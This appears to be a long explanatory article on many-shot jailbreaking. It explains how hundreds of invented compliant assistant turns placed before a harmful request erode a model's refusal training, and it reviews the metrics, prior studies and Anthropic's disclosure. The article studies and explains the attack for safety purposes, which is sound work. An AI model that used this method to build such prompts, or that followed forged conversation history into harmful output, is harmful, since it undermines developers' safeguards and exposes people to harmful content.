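# Many-shot jailbreaking with hundreds of invented dialogues

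## Context windows, refusal training and learning from examples

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way of getting an AI language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker writes a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, adds the real request at the end, and sends it all as one prompt. Each invented exchange is called a "shot". A few shots have little effect, but with enough of them, up to hundreds, the model may answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

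A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Researchers had already published many jailbreaks, but this one was surprising because it exploited the growing amount of text that models could take in at once. Developers had reasonably presented this growth as an improvement, since it let a model work through a whole novel or a large body of computer code, but it also made room for hundreds of examples of bad behaviour. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called the longer input a double-edged sword and the attack "disarmingly simple" in its announcement *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2 April 2024).

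### A chat as one long text

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces averaging about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the developer's standing instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, and the new question. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and by the time of the announcement some models had windows of 1,000,000 tokens or more.

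"Memory" is a loose word for this. The weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves, stay the same while someone chats with it. What keeps the conversation going is that the model receives the transcript again at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's guide for programmers, tells them that by default they must send the full conversation history with each request. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes. That changes who stores the transcript, but the model still has nothing else to go on.)

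Role tags divide the transcript into parts and show the model who is supposed to have written each one. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), almost all chat models accept some version of three roles: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. In training, the model learns that system text is authoritative, that user text can contain anything, including typos, rude words and harmful requests, and that assistant text is usually its own output. The assistant text in training mostly shows the model following instructions while staying within its limits.

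But an assistant tag doesn't prove that the model wrote what follows it. Anthropic's guide says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that programmers can write them. In May 2024, a month after the announcement, Anthropic's *Request and response examples for the Messages API* already allowed "synthetic assistant messages". Developers have ordinary reasons to use them, such as showing the model a good answer or continuing a conversation that began with a different model.

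A genuine earlier answer and an invented one reach the model in the same form, as tokens after a tag. The model keeps no separate record of what it generated, so it has nothing to check the transcript against. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed each of 150 short texts in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and examined how 25 openly available models handled the copies. In 13 of the models, the internal representations set the assistant-labelled copy apart from the other two. Seven of those 13 also went by the label when asked who had written the text, claiming the assistant copy as their own. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant copy and at most 0.07 for the others.

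When the researchers replaced a few of the internal values that carry the label, the models stopped claiming assistant messages as their own. Planting those values in a user message made the models claim it, some strongly and others only slightly. Because the wording was identical in every copy, the experiment didn't measure whether a model might notice that a forged answer doesn't sound like something it would write.

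### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training, a language model continues text, and it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a recipe. Most developers then use two further stages of training to teach the model to refuse. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model of the same name, describes both stages in unusual detail.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good answers, and for a harmful prompt the good answer is a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the good answers more probable. Meta counted errors only on the tokens of the answer, so the model learned how to reply, not how to write like a user.

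Reinforcement learning from human preferences takes more steps. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from two variants of the model, and picked the better one; for the safety part of the work, the guidelines told them to concentrate on adversarial prompts. Meta gathered about 1.4 million such comparisons for helpfulness and safety together. It used them to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a conversation with its final answer and gives the answer a score. For each comparison the training minimises

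−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer),

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred one is ahead by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13. Repeated over many comparisons, this pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart. Meta built one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict: a complete answer to a dangerous question is helpful and unsafe at once. The chat model then produces answers, the reward models score them, and training shifts the weights toward answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started from.

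After enough rounds of this, the model is likely to refuse a harmful request. The two stages make the harmful answer improbable in the situations that training covered, which were mostly short conversations, but they don't remove the model's ability to write it.

The published figures bear this out, at least for the data that developers have described. *Llama 2* gives statistics for the preference data it used, which included an open collection from Anthropic of about 44,000 comparisons about harmlessness. Dialogues in that collection averaged 3 turns, and examples averaged 152.5 tokens, or a little over a hundred words. A window of 1,000,000 tokens is more than 6,000 times as long. Meta's own data averaged 3.9 turns and 798.5 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives averages of 3.8 turns and 1,041.6 tokens for the preference data behind Meta's next generation of models, so the examples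 had grown by about 30% in a year but the dialogues had no more turns. These averages can hide occasional long conversations, and none of the figures covers Claude 2.0, the model on which Anthropic ran most of its experiments.

*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether short safety training carries over to long inputs, using two open models of modest size. Training on an even mix of ordinary short safety data and general long-document data improved safety on long inputs only a little. Training on long texts that contained risky questions, paired with safe answers, helped more. It also worked better than training on the same questions and answers with the long text cut. The test was multiple choice, so it measured whether a model could pick the safe reply, which is easier than writing one.

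In a separate paper also titled *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models write their answers. They gave 16 models risky instructions, both alone and with a document averaging about 5,400 words. Every model gave fewer safe answers with the document. The share of safe answers fell least for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 89.9% to 77.7%, and most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 74.2% to 13.4%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring. With a document, a model had to answer safely both when the instruction came before the text and when it came after, while without one it had to answer safely only once. This difference seems unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points.

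OpenAI has noticed something similar in everyday use of ChatGPT. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It was describing real conversations with people in distress, not invented dialogues, and it gave no figures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it announced updates meant to catch risk that builds up over time.

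Training data has also grown longer since Llama 3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data for one of the models used in building Beam that included conversations of up to 32 turns and inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens. The stated purpose of the long inputs was to preserve the model's skill with long documents, not to train refusals. "Mostly short" fairly describes the safety training of the models in the 2024 demonstration, but it is less certain to be true of models from late 2026.

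### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains twenty exchanges in which a user asks about everyday things, such as how to boil an egg or why the sky is blue, and the assistant always answers in rhyme. Nothing in the prompt mentions rhyme. If the user then asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, a capable model will very probably answer in rhyme. In a new chat without those exchanges, it answers the same question in prose.

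In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. It follows fairly naturally from the way a language model predicts what comes next in a text. If twenty answers out of twenty have rhymed, the likeliest next answer rhymes too. Researchers still disagree about the internal mechanism, but the ability is clearly useful. In an example from Ackerman and Panickssery, a model given a list of English words with their French translations translates the next English word without being told to. Longer context windows allow more examples, and *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports significant gains on a wide variety of tasks when the number of examples rises from a few to hundreds or thousands. Switching the ability off to stop a jailbreak would therefore also remove a good part of what customers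 pay for.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses examples of compliance instead of rhyming. Every invented answer in the prompt goes along with a harmful request, and the last request, the real one, is harmful too. Refusal training makes the model likely to open its reply to such a request with an apology or a polite refusal, while the examples make it likely to start on the task. Both influences affect the probabilities of the same first few words, and the result depends on their relative strength. Anthropic's announcement reports that the model still refuses after one invented exchange or a handful, but often doesn't after a very large number.

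The assistant tag probably makes the examples more effective. In training, text under that tag nearly always showed the model behaving as it should, so the model has had little practice treating assistant turns as suspect. In the research paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues hypothesized that the attack works through much the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning.

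Some later work treats the examples as a kind of temporary training. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) builds on research that interprets in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which each example shifts the model's behaviour slightly, as a small training step would, except that the effect ends with the prompt. On this view, hundreds of compliant answers amount to a short course of training that opposes the developer's, which would explain why the number of examples matters so much. This is still an interpretation, and the model's weights do not change.

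### Attack success rate and negative log-likelihood

Researchers measure how well the attack works in two ways. One is the attack success rate, the share of test requests that get a harmful answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, the rate was 61% before the company added a defence.

Studies differ in how they decide which answers count as harmful. Anil and colleagues used a refusal classifier, a program that sorts answers into refusals and everything else. Ackerman and Panickssery asked two other language models whether each answer was appropriate. A refusal classifier would presumably count a compliant answer as harmful even if it were useless or wrong, so a rate of harmful answers means little unless readers know how the answers were judged, and rates from different studies are hard to compare.

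The negative log-likelihood needs no judge. The researcher fixes a particular harmful answer in advance and reads off the probability that the model gives to it. In the notation of Anil and colleagues, for a prompt with n shots, each made of a question q and an answer a, followed by the real request q\* and the chosen answer a\*, the quantity is

−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*),

averaged over many requests and many selections of shots. Lower values mean that the answer is more likely. Take a particular rhymed reply about the wine stain. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100, the value is 4.6, and if twenty rhyming examples raise the probability to 1 in 10, the value falls to 2.3.

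Negative log-likelihood is useful because it changes long before harmful answers appear in sampled replies. Suppose more shots raise the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A researcher who samples a hundred replies at each stage will almost certainly find no harmful ones and report a success rate of 0% both times, but the negative log-likelihood will drop from 11.5 to 9.2.

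The negative log-likelihood is summed over a whole answer, so longer answers tend to get larger values. Ackerman and Panickssery average over the tokens instead, and on one of their sets of harmful questions they estimate that jailbreaks begin at a value of around 1.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each successive token. A hundred-token answer at that level would score 100 on the summed version, so values from different studies can't be compared without checking which version each one uses. The value also measures the likelihood of only one particular answer, so it can stay high when the model complies in different words, which would still show up in the attack success rate.

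## 2023: short fake dialogues and longer context windows

When Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, it acknowledged that researchers had already studied short versions of the attack. It gave this as one reason for publishing, since someone else would probably soon discover the long version. Anil and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 as the earlier work, but only one of them tested invented dialogues.

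### Wrong labels and short dialogues

The older of the two, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023), sorts the jailbreaks that people were sharing on social media into types. One type, called "few-shot hacking", puts a few misleading examples into the input. For example, a company might use a model to mark customer comments as positive or negative. An attacker sends two comments with the labels swapped, followed by a third with no label, hoping that the model will mislabel the third one too. Like many-shot jailbreaking, this uses in-context learning against the developer's instructions, but it isn't a fake dialogue, because nobody in the examples asks for anything harmful and no assistant complies.

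Rao and colleagues also used the word "jailbreak" broadly, for any malicious input that pulls a model away from the developer's task, such as one that makes a translation program print a silly phrase instead of a translation. They wrote 55 jailbreaks by hand for four tasks (translation, hate-speech detection, summarising and writing code) and combined 37 of them with 100 different inputs each, which made 3,700 prompts. They ran these on models including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the open models OPT, BLOOM and FLAN-T5. Human raters read a sample of 800 results from four models. The attacker got the intended result in 11% of cases on OPT and 20% on FLAN-T5, with two OpenAI models in between. Those rates pool all the types of jailbreak, so they don't measure how well a few wrong labels work. The most successful type was role play, where the prompt sets up a story or persona that seems to call for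 the forbidden answer.

The paper is probably more useful now as a warning about scoring. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 and a set of simple programs check about 33,700 outputs, and the two methods agreed on only 61% of them. Occasionally the jailbreak in the text that GPT-4 was checking worked on GPT-4 itself. (All these figures come from a revised version of the paper, which cites work from 2024.)

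Wei, Wang and Wang came much closer to many-shot jailbreaking in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. In the paper's first version, from October 2023, they put one to five invented exchanges before a harmful request. Each exchange showed an assistant complying with a different harmful request. They tried 100 requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. The attack success rate was 0% without examples, 10% with one, 12% with two, 18% with three, 31% with four and 44% with five.

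For comparison, they ran GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply. GCG succeeded on 98% or 99% of the requests, but it took about 30 minutes per request, and the strings it finds look like gibberish. A filter that rejects very improbable text blocked all of them. The fake dialogues took about five seconds each. They were ordinary prose, so they all passed the filter, and their success rate stayed at 44%.

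Even so, there were decent reasons at the end of 2023 to think the effect could be contained. Vicuna was an easy target, which Wei and colleagues later called "relatively weak". They had also found that a developer could make a model more cautious by putting examples of refusals in the prompt. A few months later, Anil and colleagues concluded that the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is enough to handle the short version of the attack. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0. Wei and colleagues still wrote that the flexibility they had found posed serious challenges for safety.

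Their revised version gives more support to the worry. It cites work from April 2024, so its results were probably not public before Anthropic's announcement. They used up to 20 examples and added three models: GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen. The requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the rates are averages over three runs, each with newly chosen examples. This time they scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases and a judge model, and a person settled the cases where the two disagreed.

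| Invented exchanges | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | did not fit | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | did not fit | did not fit | did not fit | 81% |

The Vicuna figures for one and five examples are close to those of the first version. GPT-4 appeared safe from this attack at five examples, but at ten it complied almost half the time. On a second set of requests, HarmBench, GPT-4 answered 11% without any attack, 32% with ten examples and 65% with twenty.

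These results are in some tension with the conclusion that ordinary training handles the short version of the attack. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as short, since ten examples is more than a handful but far fewer than the hundreds Anthropic later tested. The models, requests and scoring also differed, and the two teams never tested the same model on the same requests. The safest reading is that five examples were too few to learn much about a well-trained model.

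### The argument that a long enough prompt always works

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, first published in April 2023, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues had already set out to prove that training can't make a model safe against every prompt if it only makes a bad behaviour rare. They argued that as long as the model has some chance of showing the behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and that longer prompts are more likely to succeed.

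The proof treats a model as a probability distribution over text, P, and splits it into two parts:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved writer, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the bad writer before anybody has typed anything. For a model with good safety training, α is very small. A prompt changes the shares. Imagine reading an anonymous letter that one of two people must have written. Each sentence makes one of them a little more likely, and your guess about the next sentence shifts accordingly. For a prompt s, the bad writer's share becomes

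α P₋(s) / (α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)),

which is Bayes's rule. This is why Anil and colleagues sum up the paper as assuming that language models do Bayesian inference over their context.

As a made-up example, suppose the bad writer starts with a share of one in a million and is ten times as likely as the good writer to produce each sentence of the prompt. After one sentence, the odds are about 1 to 100,000. After six they are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favour of the bad writer. If more training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, so that the share started at one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more sentences. Making a behaviour rarer helps in this picture, but the extra length the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

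The argument only works if the share α is above zero, so it doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. Wolf and colleagues also suppose that every sentence has a true score for a given behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and the bad writer's average score has to be below zero.

The proof depends most on an assumption called distinguishability. As the bad writer produces a long text, each new sentence must on average favour the bad writer over the good one by more than a fixed amount, β, however much text came before. (The amount is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the factor of ten in the example corresponds to about 2.3.) Any model's distribution can easily be split into two parts in many ways, but it's much less obvious that the parts stay this easy to tell apart. If they became more alike as the text went on, the evidence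 could stop accumulating before the bad writer took over, and the proof would fail.

Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues also show that neither keeping the best-behaved of several answers nor putting a fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt guarantees safety, though the instruction does make the attack longer. An attacker limited to short messages can spread the attack over a conversation. The results about instructions and conversations also assume a limit on how much the evidence can vary from one text to another.

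The theorem proves that a prompt exists, but its length depends on α and β, which nobody can look up for a commercial model. It therefore doesn't show that a particular chatbot will misbehave in response to a prompt of practical length. Wolf and colleagues estimated β in experiments on Meta's LLaMA models and found that the output moved toward the bad part as the prompt grew. That is decent evidence that the theory fits models of that family, but it doesn't show that every model divides so neatly into a good and a bad part.

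The argument also concerns the behavior a text shows, not whether the text is correct, so a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request can't give it knowledge it lacks. The argument covers only the model itself, not a separate program that reads the prompt first and blocks it.

Context length was also an obstacle in early 2023. Wolf and colleagues wrote their proof for prompts of any length and noted that it could be restricted to prompts that fit the context window. Under that restriction the guarantee no longer holds, because the prompt that the proof needs may be too long for the model to read.

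### How many examples fit

Anthropic raised the limit of Claude's context window from about 9,000 tokens to 100,000 in May 2023, and over the next nine months OpenAI and Google announced windows of 128,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Google first offered the full million to a limited group of developers. Anil and colleagues cite a window of 10 million tokens, but that figure comes from Google's research tests of Gemini 1.5, not from a product available at the time. But the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, could still take in only 4,096 tokens, so Anil and colleagues had to limit the number of examples they gave it.

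The number of invented dialogues that fit into a context window depends on their length. Anil and colleagues don't state an average length in the main part of their paper, but we can estimate it roughly. On their set of requests for harmful help, they report prompts of about 70,000 tokens, and the same experiment went up to 256 shots. If the 70,000-token prompts were the ones with 256 shots, which seems likely, each shot averaged about 273 tokens, or a little over 200 words for the question and answer together. That fits the announcement, where the answers run from a sentence to a few paragraphs.

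The revised results of Wei and colleagues offer a partial check on the estimate. Their open models had 4,096-token windows, which fitted 15 examples but not 20, so their examples also averaged at most about 273 tokens. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two teams wrote different examples, but it suggests the estimate is about the right size. Llama 2 had room for only ten examples because its standard system message took up so much of the window.

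The table below applies the estimate to some context windows that developers offered. It does not subtract the space that the system message, the real request and the answer take up, so the true numbers are slightly lower.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens | Shots of 273 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | Typical model | 4,096 | 15 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, standard version | 8,192 | 30 |
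| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 | about 365 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | about 470 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | about 730 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, limited preview | 1,000,000 | about 3,700 |

The typical context window at the start of 2023 was too short for the experiment that Anthropic published in 2024, which made it an unintended safety measure. A prompt of 70,000 tokens would have been about 17 times too long. Filling the whole window would have allowed only around 15 examples, and on Claude 2.0 the attack had no effect with five and worked consistently only with far more.

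The old limit wasn't complete protection. Ten examples of this size take up about 2,700 tokens, which would have fitted into a window from early 2023, and they were enough to get harmful answers from GPT-4 in 46% of the AdvBench tests. Twenty take about 5,500 tokens, which is over the typical limit but within that of the standard GPT-4. For models that a few examples could already jailbreak, longer windows mostly raised an already high success rate. They mattered more for models like Claude 2.0, which resisted short prompts.

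By the end of May 2023, Wolf and colleagues had published their argument about prompt length, and Claude could take in several hundred examples. Yet the experiments that Wei and colleagues published that October used at most five examples, on a model with a small context window. Anthropic did not announce many-shot jailbreaking until almost eleven months after it introduced its 100,000-token window.

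The figure of 273 tokens comes from tests in which the invented assistant writes out a full answer. Other tests in the 2024 paper use yes-or-no questions, which need far fewer tokens per shot, so a small window can hold many more of them. The number of shots is therefore a better guide to what a model has seen than the length of the prompt, though this leaves open whether length has an effect of its own.

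## April 2024: how Anthropic built and measured the attack

By the end of 2023 the newest context windows had room for hundreds of invented exchanges, but Wei and colleagues had only published results for five. Anthropic tested the attack with hundreds and published the results on 2 April 2024 in an announcement and a research paper. A revised version by Cem Anil, Esin Durmus and 32 co-authors appeared at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, already an older model by the time of the announcement, which mentioned Anthropic's new Claude 3 family.

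### What goes into the prompt

Anthropic's researchers put the invented question-and-answer pairs in random order, laid them out like an ordinary conversation between a user and the model, and added the real request at the end:

question 1, answer 1, question 2, answer 2, …, question n, answer n, real request

All of this goes to the model as a single query, and the model writes a single reply. The attacker has written both sides of the preceding "conversation" in advance. In a real conversation, the model could refuse at any turn, and the refusal would stay in the transcript as an example of good behaviour. Here it gets one chance to refuse, after up to 256 examples of compliance.

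Anil and colleagues generated the pairs with a model that follows instructions but has had no harmlessness training. Anthropic doesn't offer this model to the public, but the researchers note that people could write the pairs by hand.

An attacker who can already produce hundreds of harmful answers doesn't obviously need one more. The method is most useful when the invented answers are easier to get than the real one, for example because they concern a different subject. Anil and colleagues raised this problem, giving the example of someone who wants dangerous knowledge and has none to put in the pairs. They ran separate tests in which the pairs and the real request came from different subjects.

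The estimate of 273 tokens per pair assumes that Anthropic's longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens, held 256 pairs. But the table of success rates in the NeurIPS version stops at 205 pairs for these requests. If the longest prompts held 205 pairs, each pair would average about 340 tokens, and a window of 100,000 tokens would hold about 290 pairs rather than 365.

### Why the basic attack needed programming access

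In its basic form, the attack works only through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to a model. A programmer using the API puts the transcript together and can write the assistant's messages as well as the user's. In a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, the company's software builds the transcript from what the user types and the model's real replies. Neither product let users insert an invented history.

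In the checklist on methods and ethics that NeurIPS asks authors to fill in, Anil and colleagues listed this as one of the attack's two most important limitations. The other is that the attack sometimes fails when the invented pairs and the real request differ too much. They limited the claim to the attack "without bells and whistles", so they didn't rule out that a modified version could work in a chat window.

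The restriction kept out casual users who read about the trick and wanted to try it in a chat window, but it did nothing to stop programmers. It also doesn't apply to open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, because people can run these on their own machines and control all the text the models receive.

Models may also distinguish a user's text from their own less clearly than it appears from outside. In 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on how badly models separate their own role-tagged text from a user's text.

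### Three sets of questions

The researchers tested the attack on malicious requests, on questions about personality, and on harmless questions that they hoped the model would answer with insults.

The researchers based the malicious requests on the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which set out what customers may not do with the models. The model without harmlessness training then wrote about 2,500 questions in each of four categories. The researchers removed duplicates, picked 200 questions at random from each category, and read them to confirm that a direct answer could be harmful. Anil and colleagues seem to say that all 200 passed. If so, probably no more than about 1.5% of the questions in a category would fail the check. They don't describe a similar check of the invented answers.

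The names of the four categories vary between parts of the NeurIPS paper, which uses five names in all and four in each part.

| Category | In the description of the set | Among the sample questions | In the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or misleading content | yes | yes | yes |
| Illegal or highly regulated goods and services | yes | yes | yes |
| Violent, hateful or threatening content | yes | no | yes |
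| Abusive or fraudulent content | yes | yes | no |
| Discrimination | no | yes | yes |

The researchers don't explain the mismatch. They may have written questions for five categories and reported four, or they may have renamed one. The total of 10,000 fits four categories of 2,500, which makes a renaming a little more likely. Anthropic's announcement used the same four categories as the results and gave drugs and gambling as examples of regulated content. The mismatch casts little doubt on the overall finding, but the published rates for discrimination are based on questions that the paper's description of the set leaves out, so readers can't be sure that the hand check covered them.

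The personality questions came from a public collection of yes-or-no questions, each written to bring out an unpleasant trait. The researchers mainly tested psychopathy, but also narcissism, Machiavellianism, a wish to acquire resources, and the belief that the ends justify the means, with 2,000 questions for each trait.

The answer to each of these questions is a single word, so many pairs fit into a small window, and the researchers could put the same questions to models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. But the questions are a weak test of danger, because a chatbot that answers "yes" to a question about psychopathy harms nobody. A model that answered at random would also give the bad answer about half the time, so a rate of 50% here means far less than a rate of 50% on the malicious requests. The questions can show whether the model drops the character that its training gave it.

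For the insults, the researchers took 568 harmless questions that people had written while Anthropic was gathering data on helpfulness, such as whether the model knows anything about Cantonese opera. In the invented pairs, the assistant answers questions like these with abuse. The researchers read the answers to confirm that they were insulting.

This set probably shows the effect of the examples more clearly than malicious requests do. When the request and the examples are both harmful, it can be hard to tell which caused the reply. A question about opera gives the model no reason to be rude, so the examples must be responsible for any abuse in the reply. A filter that read only the final question would also find nothing wrong with it.

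### Deciding which answers were harmful

For the malicious requests, Anil and colleagues had Claude 2.0 judge whether each reply refused or pushed back, or was potentially harmful. They gave it about a dozen examples that people had labelled, so the judge, like the attack, relied on in-context learning. Its verdicts matched human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 replies from language models to questions in the set.

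That leaves about 40 mistakes in 2,000. If the judge mistook 2% of refusals for harmful answers, a model that refused everything would appear to comply 2% of the time. This is unlikely, since the published rates with one or two invented pairs are all below 1%. If the judge instead mistook some harmful answers for refusals, the attack would look slightly weaker than it was. Either error is small compared with the rates Anthropic reported for its longest prompts, which were above 50% in three of the four categories.

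Claude 2.0 also judged its own replies. This carried some risk, since Rao and colleagues had found in 2023 that a jailbreak sometimes took control of the model grading it. The risk was probably lower here because each item in Anthropic's accuracy test was one question with one reply, so the judge's input apparently didn't include the hundreds of invented pairs that came before the reply.

The researchers needed a different way to judge insults, because a model that politely answers a question about opera hasn't refused anything. They again used Claude 2.0, this time asking whether the reply contained anything rude, mean or irreverent. They adjusted the wording of this prompt by hand and don't give an accuracy figure. A harmless joke might count as irreverent.

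Anil and colleagues write that they sampled 512 items from each category, but the success rates in their table for the malicious requests appear to come from 256 replies per category. Every rate is a whole multiple of 1/256 (0.39%, 0.78%, 1.17% and so on). With 512 replies, about half of the nonzero rates should fall between those steps, and none does.

With that many replies, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Anil and colleagues don't print error bars. They argue that, with a limited computing budget, showing the same trend on several sets of questions is more valuable than measuring one set very precisely. That seems fair for showing that a curve rises steeply, but it is less helpful for comparing two categories a few points apart.

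A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and GPT-4 as the judge. The team first compared GPT-4 with HarmBench's own classifier on 200,000 replies, and the two agreed on 91%. In 77% of the disagreements, the HarmBench classifier had labeled the reply harmful and GPT-4 had not. After reading many of these replies, the team concluded that GPT-4 was more often right. On the 200,000 replies, GPT-4 would give a rate of harmful answers about 5 percentage points lower than the classifier would. The team's results could be low for the same reason, though nobody measured by how much. Anil and colleagues call the replication "unofficial", but the people who ran it were co-authors of the paper.

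### The likelihood of a harmful answer

The researchers also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Their full definition specifies where the invented pairs and the real request come from:

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how unlikely the model is, on average, to give the answer a\* to a final question q\* after a prompt containing n question-and-answer pairs: NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]. Each pair (qᵢ, aᵢ) is drawn from D, and the final pair (q\*, a\*) is drawn from D\*.

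Here P is the probability the model gives the chosen harmful answer a\* after reading n invented question-answer pairs (qᵢ, aᵢ) and the real request q\*. The pool D supplies the invented pairs, D\* supplies the real request and its answer, and E is the average over many draws from both.

In most of the experiments D and D\* were the same pool, so the invented questions resembled the real one.

The value is easy to interpret for a yes-or-no question. If the model gives the bad answer a probability of 90%, the value is about 0.1. For the malicious requests, where an answer can take several paragraphs, Anthropic's values were mostly between 400 and 560. A value of 400 means a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁴, so nobody will ever see that exact text. For long answers, the value shows whether harmful text is becoming more or less likely, but nobody can convert it into a success rate.

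#### Seeing change while success is rare

The NLL is most useful when the attack hardly ever works. With 256 replies at each prompt length, the smallest nonzero success rate is one harmful reply, or 0.39%, but the NLL can fall even if every reply is a refusal.

Collecting more replies would also work, but it takes a lot of tokens when harmful replies are rare. A developer might want to know whether a defence has cut the success rate of the longest prompts to 1 in 1,000 or to 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, the developer would need about 10,000 replies to see one harmful reply. At 70,000 tokens per prompt, that is 700 million tokens for a single point on a graph.

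Measuring probabilities takes much less computation. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a probability for every token. One pass over a prompt with 128 pairs gives 128 measurements, from the first answer, which has no examples before it, to the last, which has 127. Anil and colleagues used this shortcut and built their prompts so that the measurements for different numbers of shots shared most of their pairs. This reduced the noise in the curves but introduced some bias, as they acknowledge. They did something similar for the success rates, ending the short and long prompts with the same requests.

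#### What can mislead

The NLL can fall even when the model is no more willing to help. D and D\* are usually the same pool, so the invented answers and the chosen answer a\* tend to look alike. If they are all numbered lists, a model that has just read a hundred numbered lists will give more probability to another one. The success rate avoids this problem because a refusal is still a refusal in any layout. The evidence is therefore most convincing where the NLL falls and the success rate rises, as happened on the malicious requests.

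Averaging NLL across requests can also hide a few very weak spots where an attacker would often succeed. Suppose a model answers one request harmfully half the time and another once in a million tries. The average success rate is 25%, but the average NLL is about 7.3, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 1,400.

The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities for a text that the researchers choose, which outsiders may not have. Google's models didn't support this, so Anil and colleagues left them out of their comparison between developers.

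### The decision to publish

Before making the attack public, Anthropic told other AI developers about it, shared the details in confidence with researchers at universities and rival companies, and put some defences in place on its own systems. Anil and colleagues report in the NeurIPS version, but not in Anthropic's April 2024 version, that they held a disclosure meeting with many language model providers and discussed possible defences there. Neither version names the companies or dates the meeting, so it is unclear how long the companies had to prepare.

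Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing:

- It wanted a fix as soon as possible. It had found the problem hard to solve and hoped that more researchers would speed up the work.
- It wanted AI companies and researchers to get used to sharing such weaknesses openly.
- It thought that somebody else would probably discover the attack soon, if they hadn't already, because the method is so simple and short versions were in print.
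- It believed that current models didn't yet pose "truly catastrophic risks" but that future ones might, which made this a good time to work on jailbreaks.

No prominent researcher seems to have argued in public that Anthropic should have kept the method to itself, but much of the case for withholding it comes from the paper. In their statement on broader impacts, Anil and colleagues concede that malicious people can easily adopt the attack. It requires no access to a model's internals and no special software, unlike the automated search for character strings that Wei and colleagues used for comparison in 2023. Someone could have tried the method the day it was announced, while a developer would have had to build a defence and check that it didn't spoil the product.

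Anthropic also had no finished defence to offer, whereas software companies often try to have a patch ready before they describe a security hole in public. In the NeurIPS checklist, Anil and colleagues write that they provide "an effective mitigation", meaning a warning that the developer places around the user's prompt. The warning worked well in their tests, but in the main text they leave it to future work to measure how much it reduces the model's usefulness.

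The early briefings also partly weaken Anthropic's first reason for publishing. The large developers, who were best placed to fix the problem in their own models, already knew about the attack. Publication mainly informed people whom nobody had briefed, such as smaller developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, and academics without contacts at Anthropic. They would otherwise have been exposed to an attack they hadn't heard of, so publishing did help, but less than that reason suggests.

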